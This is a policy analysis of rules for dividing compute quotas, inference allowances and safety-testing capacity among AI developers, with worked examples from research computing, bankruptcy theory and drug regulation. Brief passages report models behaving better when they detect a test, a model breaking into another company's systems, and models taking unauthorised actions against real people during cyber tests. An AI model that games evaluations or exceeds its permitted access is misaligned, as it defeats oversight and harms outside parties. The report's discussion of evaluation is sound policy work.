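The model is emissions trading, in which a government hands out permits to pollute and companies buy and sell them. Bornstein and Bedi would give each large AI company free annual allowances of electric power for inference:

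allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of computing operations the company performs. The benchmark is the power that a reasonably efficient company needs per operation. The assistance factor is normally 1, but a regulator could raise it for a company that runs on clean energy or lower it for one that broke the rules the year before.

Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of computing, and the benchmark is 1 unit of power per unit of computing. Each gets 100 allowances. The first needs 0.8 units of power per unit of computing, so its allowances cover 125 units of computing and it can sell the ones it doesn't need. The second needs 1.25, so its allowances cover only 80 units of computing, and it must buy more allowances, become more efficient or serve fewer customers.

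Despite the name, this formula doesn't set a cap on its own, because allowances rise with output. If every company doubles its inference, the total number of allowances eventually doubles too. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall each year as companies become more efficient. A regulator that wanted a firm limit would have to choose a total first and scale everyone's allowances to fit.

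They reject giving every company the same number of allowances. They think it would be unfair for OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users, to get no more than Harvey AI, a much smaller company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Uniform allowances, they argue, would probably force the leading companies to limit how many users they serve and lose revenue. They also worry that companies would move abroad to escape the expense, so the allowances are free.

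Their mathematical model doesn't support the claim about users, however. In it, a company chooses the amount of computing, x, that maximises

−x^(−k) − ax

The first term stands for the model's errors, which shrink as the company uses more computing. The constant k determines how quickly they shrink, and a is the cost of each operation. Without trading, the best choice is

x = (k ÷ a)^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

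With trading, every operation also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold at a price b. The best choice becomes

x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

This is always smaller when b is positive. For example, with k = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.03, computing falls from 10 to 5.

But the company's allowance doesn't appear in the second formula. A company with an allowance of 8 would use 5 and sell 3, while one with an allowance of 3 would use 5 and buy 2. So within the model, uniform allowances would make OpenAI pay other companies for permits but wouldn't make it serve fewer people. That expense may still be unfair, or a reason to relocate.

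The proof also takes the price of allowances as given. If there were only two companies, each with an allowance of 8, each would want to sell 3 but neither would want to buy. The price would have to fall to about 0.006, at which each would use its full 8. How far computing falls therefore depends on how many allowances the regulator issues, which the proof does not specify.

Bornstein and Bedi further assume that companies are rational, face a constant cost per operation, never exceed their allowances and can't save them for later years. The formula doesn't include customer numbers, so a company with a thousand users makes the same choice as one with a hundred million if their costs are the same. Under these assumptions, putting a price on inference reduces it, but the result doesn't support one way of dividing the allowances over another.

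The scheme would also be a poor fit for pacing. Larsen and Dean want developers to move compute from capabilities R&D to serving customers, and a price on serving customers would discourage that. An AI agent helping a developer build its next model would need no allowance, because it isn't serving a customer.

### How shared research computers divide time

Public computing programmes use allocation rules every day, and the right rule seems to depend heavily on what is scarce. In *FAIR-Compute*, a roadmap for British research computing, Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) contrast two facilities. They interviewed the people who run both, along with staff from five other organisations.

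DiRAC serves physicists and astronomers, whose main shortage is processing time. They apply for credits measured in processor-hours, and reviewers judge a project's scientific merit separately from its computing needs. DiRAC assesses about 67 applications per round. Unused credits expire every quarter, and past use affects a project's priority. Small projects face a review if they use less than 50% of their allocation, and large projects if they use less than 80%.

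JASMIN, a facility for environmental data, is mainly short of storage. It has a much lighter system for dividing processing time, based on the principle that nobody should monopolise the machine. Each consortium of researchers gets a share based on its historical need, and other users can use the spare capacity.

Zachariadis and colleagues found no agreed meaning of "fair" among the people they consulted. Some associated it with scientific merit, and others with shares in proportion to funding, equal access or national priorities. They also ran a survey, but only ten people answered, mostly staff and funders who deal with users, so it is weak evidence of how common each view is. If people who run public research computers disagree about what is fair, AI companies with billions of dollars at stake are unlikely to find the answer obvious.

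The interviews are also relevant to claims based on stated need. Researchers have to say in advance how long a job will run, and they routinely ask for more time than they need, partly because the system stops any job that overruns. Facilities usually charge for the time a job reserves, whether or not it does useful work. A compute quota based on reserved chips would likewise count chips whether or not they did useful work.

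Larger programmes add conditions on who can apply. The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024, grants researchers and teachers time on machines that federal agencies and companies contribute. The EU's AI Factories, aimed particularly at start-ups and small firms, opened to companies in 2025 with separate routes for small trials and large projects. Both programmes direct compute towards applicants who have little of their own, whereas a quota based on past use gives more to those who have already used more.

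According to Zachariadis and colleagues, the American research programme ACCESS gives researchers credits that they can spend on different machines, at exchange rates based on benchmark tests. The international computing grid for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, now tests its machines on real scientific workloads, with results reproducible to within 1%. Regulators could compare chips in a similar way to set H100-equivalents.

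### Fair-share priority

Many shared computers don't give users a fixed quota. When a processor becomes free, scheduling software such as Slurm calculates a priority score for each waiting job and starts the one with the highest score, if there is room for it. Zachariadis and colleagues give the general form:

priority = weighted sum of waiting time, fair-share score, service level, job size and other factors

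The fair-share score falls as a user's recent consumption rises, and older consumption gradually stops counting. If its weight halves every week, for instance, 1,000 processor-hours from two weeks ago count as 250. One standard formula in Slurm is

fair-share score = 2^(−recent share of use ÷ target share)

A university with a target of 10% of the machine scores 0.5 if it has used exactly 10%, 0.25 if it has used 20%, and about 0.71 if it has used 5%.

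Empire AI, a New York consortium, uses this kind of scheduling for 192 GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, which ten institutions share. Arias, in *The Empire AI Alpha Fairshare and Performance Model*, gives the weights as 50,000 for fair share, 10,000 for waiting time and 5,000 for job size. Suppose the university that used 20% has a job that has already earned the maximum score for waiting, and the university that used 5% has just submitted a job of the same size. Using the fair-share scores above, and leaving out the equal points for size, the first job has 12,500 + 10,000 = 22,500 points. The second has about 35,400, all from fair share, so it goes first.

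No institution may use more than 96 GPUs at once. This limit is half the cluster, and about five times the 19 or so GPUs that each of the ten institutions would get under equal quotas. Two busy institutions could therefore fill the cluster for a while when the others are using little, but fair share then lowers their priority until the others catch up.

Zachariadis and colleagues tested several rules in simulations based on records from Anvil, a computer at Purdue University. With the real workload, only about 25% of the machine was busy under every rule, and the results were nearly identical. With a heavier artificial workload, the results differed substantially. Jobs waited an average of 113 minutes when served in order of arrival, compared with 81 minutes under a rule that used job size to set priority.

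They also varied the weights. One setting kept 87.4% of the machine busy, but jobs took on average 13.3 times as long from submission to completion as they needed to run. Another setting kept 86.5% busy and reduced that ratio to 8.2. Technical staff who choose the weights are therefore making a policy choice between keeping the machine busy and shortening waits.

### Dividing several resources at once

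Computing jobs need memory and ordinary processors (CPUs) as well as GPUs, so equal shares of one resource can leave very unequal shares of another. Empire AI therefore reserves 12 CPU cores with every GPU. Arias explains that this prevents users from requesting a GPU with no cores to make their usage look small.

Ali Ghodsi and colleagues (2011) proposed a more general solution in *Dominant Resource Fairness*. A user's dominant resource is the one they take the largest share of, and the rule makes these shares as equal as possible across users.

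In their example, a machine has 9 CPUs and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 gigabytes, which is 1/9 of the CPUs and 2/9 of the memory, so memory is A's dominant resource. Each of user B's tasks needs 3 CPUs and 1 gigabyte, which is 1/3 of the CPUs and 1/18 of the memory, so B's is CPUs. The rule gives A three tasks and B two:

| User | Tasks | CPUs | Memory | Dominant share |
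| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 3 of 9 | 12 of 18 GB | 2/3 of memory |
| B | 2 | 6 of 9 | 2 of 18 GB | 2/3 of CPUs |

All the CPUs are now in use, so neither user can run another task. Each user has two thirds of the resource it needs most. If they had split the machine in half, with 4.5 CPUs and 9 gigabytes each, A could have run two whole tasks and B only one.

Ghodsi and colleagues prove that, under the rule, no user can do better by misstating what its tasks need, and every user does at least as well as it would with an equal share of each resource. The proofs assume that users need resources in fixed proportions and care only about how many tasks they can run. A compute cap counted in H100-equivalents covers only one resource, so with equal weights the rule reduces to equal awards.

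### Why rivals with their own chips are different

A university gains computing power by joining a shared machine, so the proof that everyone does at least as well as with an equal slice is a good reason for it to join. The proof is not a reason for a frontier developer to accept a quota smaller than its own fleet, because the developer would lose computing power.

Fair-share scheduling also relies on turn-taking. A research group that waits this month gets higher priority next month, and most research can tolerate the delay. But for a developer racing to release a model first, extra compute may be much less useful after a rival's release than before it. A quota that averages use over a year could therefore seem fair and still determine which developer releases first.

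The operator of a shared machine can enforce its rules directly, because a job without priority doesn't start. It also has a complete record of who used what. AI developers run their own data centres and keep their own records, so a quota on them needs outside auditors. Peer review, which astronomers use to judge each other's proposals, would also be awkward for AI companies, because OpenAI would be unlikely to send Google a description of its next training run.

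DiRAC takes back unused credits because an idle supercomputer wastes public money. Under a compute cap, the same rule would defeat the cap's purpose by pushing developers to use their whole quota on capabilities research.

Antitrust law is also a bigger obstacle for developers dividing a compute cap than for universities sharing a computer, because the developers are agreeing to do less rather than pooling resources to do more research. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, existing US exemptions, including one for cooperative research, would only partly protect such an agreement.

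## How can limited safety-testing capacity be divided?

Safety-testing time mostly has to be allocated in whole tests, because a developer that gets only part of the test it needs may have no verdict and so be unable to release its model. Developers that don't get a test have to wait. Compute is easier to divide, since a developer that gets 60% of the compute it wanted can train a smaller model or take longer to train a large one.

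No evaluator appears to publish a rule for choosing whose model it tests first. The account of current practice below relies on statements by evaluators and developers and on press reports. The comparison of rules uses arithmetic on invented numbers, and the evidence on fees comes from drug regulation.

### Who tests unreleased models

The main public tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It has agreements with five developers: OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.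 Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened or missing safeguards, so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who got around the safeguards. The announcement doesn't give the staff or time each evaluation took, so the total is hard to convert into evaluator-weeks.

Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which reported in 2025 that it had £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. The institute found that Anthropic's Mythos model could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. The same attack would take people 20 hours, according to *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026).

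The private evaluators are mostly small nonprofits with different specialities. METR measures what AI agents can do on their own, Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers, and SecureBio tests for biological risks. A biology team can't easily run Apollo's tests, so a spare week at one evaluator may not help a developer waiting for another.

METR is the best documented of them. It raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but developers give it free access to their models.

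Developers attach conditions to the access they give outside testers. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final model, a version without guardrails and the model's raw written reasoning. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

Most tests are short. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published durations with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them, so individual entries may contain errors:

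| Model | Evaluator | Reported time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | a one-week window |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most systemic risks. None of the tests in the table lasted that long. Apollo also had early access to Claude Opus 4.6, but it declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed to develop would have taken too long.

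### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary route to government testing. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' cyber capabilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that get it early to strengthen their defences.

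In the text, the 30-day period ends with the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. Press reports usually describe it as 30 days before public release.

A draft from May allowed a window of up to 90 days, but some industry officials wanted only 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. The White House called off a planned signing in May because of worries about slowing innovation, as Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports. Companies that lobby over a few weeks' delay for a voluntary test would probably fight harder over their place in a compulsory queue.

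The order explicitly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement. Ball and Frazier had argued a month earlier that the president probably couldn't impose one under existing law, and suggested a voluntary window of two or three weeks. The order also has no rule for when several developers want testing in the same month.

Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline and briefed the largest companies a few days later, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that it was still secret. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes some of the contents, based on other reports and a person familiar with the briefing. The framework apparently covers closed models that are state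 of the art and pose a national security risk, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. During the review, the company's own staff would have only limited access to the model.

That last condition could make a slot more burdensome than the 30-day limit suggests, because the developer would also lose some use of its new model for research.

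### Embedded evaluators since September

Amodei promised embedded evaluators and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly did the same, but the two companies' arrangements have so far been quite different. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets outsiders see the information and report their conclusions.

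Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators investigate a narrow topic and need approval to publish.

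The first results show that those redactions leave readers having to take much of the evaluators' reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

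On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, and Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a training stage that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI acknowledges that this study is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed.

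The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, for instance, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo speaks to. OpenAI says that its rules balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that this is only a first phase.

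Embedding evaluators in a company takes up a lot of testing capacity. Apollo's four months at OpenAI amount to about 17 evaluator-weeks on a single developer, counting its six people as one evaluator. METR is working inside two companies at once. Companies that choose their auditors late under the White House accord may find the most experienced evaluators already busy.

### Dividing 60 evaluator-weeks

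Suppose Alpha plans six releases this year, Beta three and Gamma one. Each release needs 10 evaluator-weeks, which might be five evaluators working for two weeks. The ten releases need 100 evaluator-weeks, but only 60 are available.

The proportional and equal-awards formulas for compute give these results:

| Rule | Weeks for Alpha, Beta, Gamma | Complete tests | Weeks outside complete tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
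| Proportional | 36, 18, 6 | 3, 1, 0 | 20 |
| Equal awards | 25, 25, 10 | 2, 2, 1 | 10 |
| Six weeks for every model | 36, 18, 6 | 0, 0, 0 | 60 |

Sixty weeks are enough for six complete tests, but the proportional rule produces four and equal awards produce five. Giving every model six weeks produces none, although it looks the most even-handed. In practice, a test that stopped early might still find something useful, such as a serious cyber risk, but it wouldn't provide the complete assessment on which a release depends.

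The obvious fix is to divide six tests instead of 60 weeks. The exact proportional shares are then 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6 tests, which have to be rounded to whole numbers. Countries face the same problem when they turn votes into seats in a parliament, and they have developed several methods for it.

The D'Hondt method divides each developer's number of planned releases by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the six available tests to the six largest results. If Alpha plans six releases, Beta three and Gamma one, the six largest results are 6, 3, 2 and 1.5 for Alpha and 3 and 1.5 for Beta, so Alpha gets four tests, Beta two and Gamma none. The Sainte-Laguë method divides by 1, 3, 5 and so on, which helps developers with fewer planned releases. The six largest results are then 6, 2 and 1.2 for Alpha, 3 and 1 for Beta, and 1 for Gamma, so Alpha gets three tests, Beta two and Gamma one.

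Equal awards in whole tests can produce the same division. Gamma gets its one test, and Alpha and Beta get two each. If Alpha and Beta draw lots for the sixth test and Alpha wins, the result is again three, two and one. With so few slots, the rounding method can affect the division more than the choice between equal and proportional shares.

Developers could also save unused weeks. Under the proportional rule, Gamma would collect 12 weeks over two years, enough for one test. But that wait could easily outlast the model's commercial life.

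Giving each company an equal slot works better when evaluators assess companies instead of individual releases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessed in the same four-week window. A regular review like this doesn't give a company more attention for announcing more models, and it includes models that the company uses only internally. It can't replace testing before release, because a company may finish a new model the day after the review ends.

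### Who goes first?

A developer that gets enough tests over the year can still be disadvantaged if they come late. First come, first served is the simplest way to order the queue, and it requires no judgement about whose model matters more. But if Alpha finishes its six models before the others finish any, it takes all 60 weeks of testing. Developers could also submit half-finished models to hold a place. The US framework's reported preference for launch-ready models would limit this if someone checks that submitted models are ready.

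Queues get long well before evaluators are fully booked. Suppose one team tests models in order of arrival, each test takes four weeks, and models arrive at random. The average wait before a test begins is then

wait = test length × busy share ÷ (2 × (1 − busy share))

Models wait an average of 2 weeks if the team is busy half the time, 8 weeks if it is busy 80% of the time, and 18 weeks if it is busy 90% of the time. Developers often time releases to answer a rival, so models probably arrive closer together than this formula assumes, which would make the real waits longer. It is therefore worth paying for some idle evaluator time to keep waits down.

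Delay also costs some developers more than others. If one developer's model needs a 10-week test and another's needs 2 weeks, and waiting costs them $20 million and $10 million a week respectively, testing the shorter one first causes $40 million in losses from waiting, compared with $100 million if the longer one goes first. The general rule is to divide the weekly cost of delay by the length of the test and start with the highest result. In practice, developers would exaggerate their losses, and lost revenue is a poor measure of what the public loses by waiting.

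Giving priority to the riskiest models is closer to the purpose of testing. The June order already does this crudely by singling out models with advanced cyber capabilities. But evaluators need to know something about a model's risk before they test it, so they could screen every model briefly first. If each screening takes one week, screening ten models leaves 50 weeks, enough for five full tests. That is one fewer full test than without screening, but the five go to the models that look most dangerous.

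If every model needs a full test before release, prioritizing by risk makes the safest-looking models wait longest. Prioritizing by risk only makes sense if models that pass the one-week screening can be released without a full test. Safety would then depend heavily on that screening, which is a concern particularly because a model might behave better when it detects a test.

Testing the riskiest models first, with an exemption for low-risk models, seems better than any rule based on the number of planned releases. A developer can easily plan more releases, and six minor updates may need less testing than one new model.

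### Small and open-weight developers

Missing a testing slot delays one of Alpha's six products but Gamma's entire product line. This is a good reason to guarantee each developer one test before dividing the remaining slots.

Small developers also have trouble finding out what the rules are. Officials presented the US framework to only a handful of companies, according to Nolan, and smaller ones worry that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" models. Companies outside the briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in, according to Semafor. In The Decoder's view, mandatory testing would favour large, well-funded companies such as OpenAI, which has asked for it.

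The US framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their developers avoid a delay but miss out on whatever reputation a government test confers. The exclusion is hard to defend on safety grounds, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a company that hosts its own model can add safeguards or withdraw it after release.

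Evaluators can test such models after release without the developer's permission. METR has evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, and CAISI has examined DeepSeek too, as Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports. These tests can warn users, but they come too late to influence the release. They also take evaluators' time, so counting only the models developers submit will understate the demand for testing.

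### Fees and independence

All these rules divide scarce testing capacity, but more money might reduce the shortage. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. If an evaluator-week cost $50,000 (an invented figure), the missing 40 weeks would cost $2 million, or $200,000 for each of the ten releases, which would be a very small expense for a frontier developer.

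US drug regulation is the best-known precedent. Before 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed new drugs mostly with taxpayers' money, and companies often waited more than two years. Congress then let the FDA charge companies for reviews and use the money to hire more reviewers, and the FDA agreed to performance goals, including review deadlines. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Because the fees and deadlines were introduced together, these figures don't show how much of the drop came from the extra money and how much from the pressure to finish on time.

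In fiscal year 2025 the FDA charged about $4.3 million to review a drug application with clinical data, and a small company could have the fee waived for its first one. The FDA also prioritizes applications, aiming to review standard ones in ten months and those for potential major medical advances in six.

Some companies can buy a faster review. Congress created vouchers that entitle the holder to the six-month target. Companies receive them for work on neglected diseases and other priorities, and can sell them. AbbVie paid $350 million for one in 2015, though later buyers have typically paid nearer $100 million. That companies pay this much to save about four months suggests that an auction of testing slots would push small AI developers to the back of the queue.

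The fees also have drawbacks for safety. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA staff disputed the data, but an AI evaluator with a fixed 30-day window would face the same temptation to finish on the last day.

The drug fee is relatively safe for independence because a company pays it to a public agency it can't replace, whether or not the drug passes. AI evaluation doesn't yet work this way. Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic says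 evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

An evaluator that refuses payment from developers, as METR does, avoids depending on them for money but still needs them to grant access. If it publishes something embarrassing, it might get a narrower project next time. Having a public body assign evaluators and pay them from a common fund of compulsory fees would address both kinds of dependence. This would need a law, and drug regulation suggests that industry would still have influence, since the FDA negotiates its performance goals with drug companies every five years.

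More money wouldn't expand testing capacity quickly. Evaluators need staff who understand frontier models, and developers compete to hire the same people. Evaluators also need secure facilities, because models can act outside the test environment. Nolan reports that a Meta model broke into another company's systems during a test after Irregular, an outside testing company, accidentally left it with internet access. During UK AISI's cyber tests, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

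AI agents could do some of the work, but the investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives reason for caution about relying on them. The three investigators had six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that these agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers.

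## How does each rule change what developers do?

Developers who know how a regulator will calculate their quotas can try to change the inputs, for example by splitting into two companies or overstating their claims. The evidence on these responses consists of theorems about claims problems, models of races and one laboratory experiment.

### Splitting and merging

The three invented developers again claim 600, 300 and 100 under a cap of 400. Equal awards gives Alpha 150. If Alpha splits into two firms that claim 300 each, each of the four claimants gets 100. Alpha's owners now have 200, and the extra 50 comes entirely from Beta. Under the proportional rule, Alpha's two firms would get 120 each, or 240 in total, which is what Alpha would get as one firm.

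| Rule | Alpha as one firm | As two firms claiming 300 each | As six firms claiming 100 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Equal awards | 150 | 200 | 300 |
| Equal losses | 350 | 266.7 | 150 |
| Talmud | 200 | 233.3 | 300 |
| Floor of 50, rest proportional | 211.8 | 225 | 300 |

Under equal losses, developers get less if they split, because each new firm takes its own share of the cuts, and more if they merge. For example, Beta and Gamma get 50 between them as separate companies and 100 if they merge.

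O'Neill proved in 1982 that the proportional rule is the only one that resists both tactics, provided the rule also meets some basic conditions such as treating equal claims equally. *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem* (de Frutos, 1999) showed that the result holds without those conditions. The example shows why the rule must be proportional. If Alpha splits into six firms and Beta into three, ten firms, including Gamma, claim 100 each. Any rule that treats equal claims equally must give each firm 40, so the owners get 240, 120 and 40. If splitting never changes what owners get, these must also have been their quotas before the split, and they are proportional to the original claims.

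De Frutos shows that under the Talmud rule, developers gain by splitting when the cap is below half the total claims and by merging when it is above half. At a cap of 800, Beta and Gamma would get a total of 275 as separate companies but 300 as one.

The last row of the table shows a weakness in what otherwise looked like the most defensible rule, a modest floor with proportional division. Each new firm gets another floor, so if Alpha splits into six firms, the floors use up the whole cap. Setting the floor as a percentage of the cap doesn't prevent this. The regulator would have to allow only one floor per group of companies under common control. That's easy enough for wholly owned subsidiaries, but harder when a company runs its own AI lab and also owns a minority stake in another developer.

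Safety ratings create a similar problem. With strengths of 1, 2 and 3, the weighted proportional rule gave Alpha 160. If Alpha moved half its claim to a new subsidiary and got a rating of 3 for it, the two companies would receive a combined 228.6. A new subsidiary should therefore inherit its owner's rating.

Splitting a real developer would be expensive, and it might be hard to run one large training job across two supposedly separate companies. But subsidiaries could divide the experiments and share the results. De Frutos points out that banks can split a claim simply by transferring parts of it to their subsidiaries.

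### Inflated claims

The proportional rule is much easier to exploit by exaggerating. If Gamma claims 200 instead of 100, its quota rises from 40 to 72.7. The gain from claiming slightly more, per unit, is

gain = (E ÷ C) × (1 − c ÷ C)

where E is the cap, c is the developer's claim and C is the sum of all claims. This comes to 0.16 for Alpha, 0.28 for Beta and 0.36 for Gamma. Alpha gains least because every extra unit claimed lowers the fraction that everyone receives, and Alpha holds most of the claims.

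If all three developers double their claims, the quotas stay the same. But if Alpha and Beta double theirs and Gamma stays honest, Gamma's quota drops from 40 to 21. Developers might therefore exaggerate just because they expect the others to.

Under equal awards, Alpha and Beta gain nothing by claiming more, because they already receive less than they claim. Gamma could gain at most 33.3 by doing so. Equal awards therefore limits the gains from exaggeration better than the proportional rule does, but it is worse at limiting the gains from splitting.

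If nobody checks the claims, the choice of rule may hardly matter. Ashlagi, Karagözoğlu and Klaus (2012) prove in *A non-cooperative support for equal division in estate division problems* that when claimants choose their own claims, a wide class of rules, including the proportional rule, leads to equal division. If each developer can claim up to the whole cap without penalty, all three claim 400 and each gets 133.3. A quota based on stated need would probably move towards an equal quota unless someone verified the need.

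Regulators can make false claims expensive, but proving a true claim also costs money. Zumer and colleagues work out which costs make honest claims a developer's best choice. Proving a true unit must cost no more than the smallest gain the developer could get from claiming it, and claiming a false unit must cost at least the largest gain it could bring. Under the proportional rule, honesty is guaranteed for every possible set of claims only if proof is free and each false unit costs a full unit of quota.

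They find that a relative of the Talmud rule works under the widest range of costs. With three developers, it tolerates proof costing up to a third of a unit and needs false claims to cost only two thirds of a unit. It would give Alpha, Beta and Gamma 233.3, 133.3 and 33.3. (The model doesn't let anyone claim more than the whole cap, so Alpha's claim counts as 400.)

These quotas are close to the proportional ones. The proportional rule's poor result comes from extreme cases, such as one developer holding almost all the claims. With claims of 600, 300 and 100, developers do best under the proportional rule by claiming honestly if a true unit costs less than 0.16 units to prove and a false one costs more than 0.36. Both conditions seem achievable if audits are cheap.

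A simpler remedy is to base claims on audited compute use in a year that has already ended, since developers can no longer increase it. Bornstein and Bedi describe the usual formula, which sets a company's allowance at its historical use multiplied by a factor below 1 that shrinks over time.

A quota based on past use gives nothing to a company founded after the base year, however good its ideas or safety record. A regulator could hold back part of the cap for newcomers. Reserving 5% would set aside 20 units and lower Alpha's proportional quota from 240 to 228. An opinion article in The New Indian Express raises a related objection to safety certification, that it would freeze the ranking of companies when the rules take effect.

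Updating the baseline every few years would also let newcomers in, but it would encourage developers to use more compute now to earn a larger quota later, much as OPEC's reserve-based quotas gave its members a reason to report larger oil reserves. The uniform share cap has this problem from the start because it is based on each developer's current fleet. At a 20% cap, a developer can use one more chip for capabilities R&D for every five it buys.

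### Trading quotas

If developers can buy and sell quotas, the initial division may have no effect on who ends up using the compute, as with the tradable allowances for serving customers. Suppose one more unit (a thousand H100-equivalents for a year) is worth this much to a developer, in millions of dollars:

value = 10 × (1 − compute used ÷ claim)

Each developer buys units that are worth more to it than the market price and sells those that are worth less. At a price of $6 million, each wants to use 40% of its claim, so trading leaves them with 240, 120 and 40 units, whatever their initial quotas were. A different value formula would produce a different split.

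The initial quotas still determine who pays whom. Alpha has to buy 90 units for $540 million if quotas start from equal awards, but sells 110 units for $660 million if they start from equal losses. The choice of rule is therefore worth $1.2 billion to Alpha, even though it does the same amount of research under both.

The economists Robert Hahn and Robert Stavins (2011) call this the independence property in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, a study of pollution permits. They also discuss what can undermine it, including trading costs and large companies' market power.

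Market power would be hard to avoid with only a handful of frontier developers. Suppose Alpha realises that its own trades move the price, while Beta and Gamma take the price as given. Starting from equal awards, Alpha buys only 56 units, because buying more would raise the price it pays for every unit, and it ends up using 206. Starting from equal losses, it sells only 69 units to keep the price high, and ends up using 281.

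So Alpha's final use now depends on the initial division. Hahn showed in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1984) that with one dominant company, trading reaches the most efficient outcome only if that company starts with exactly the amount it would use in a competitive market. In this example, that amount is the proportional quota of 240.

Rivalry can also discourage trade, because Alpha may care how much compute Beta gets. If a unit is worth $6 million to Alpha for its own research, and each unit Beta gains costs Alpha another $3 million in lost competitive advantage, Alpha won't sell to Beta for less than $9 million. It might also buy Gamma's units and leave them unused to keep them from Beta. This hoarding is less of a concern for safety, since unused quota means less capabilities research. But a regulator that gave Beta a small quota on the assumption that it could buy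 more would have misled Beta.

The regulator could limit how much quota one developer may hold, or sell some quota directly. It should probably also restrict saving unused quota. Bornstein and Bedi would let companies keep unused allowances for future years, which makes sense when the aim is to reduce total energy use. But if the cap is meant to control the pace of development, a developer could save several years of quota and use it all in a short period.

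### Does a smaller lead make the race more dangerous?

The division rule also affects how far ahead the leader stays. If progress depends on the logarithm of compute, each doubling of compute adds the same amount of progress, so the lead depends on the ratio between two developers' compute. Proportional quotas keep Alpha's compute at six times Gamma's, while the equal awards rule reduces that ratio to 1.5. The equal losses rule raises the ratio of Alpha's compute to Beta's from 2 to 7 and leaves Gamma with nothing.

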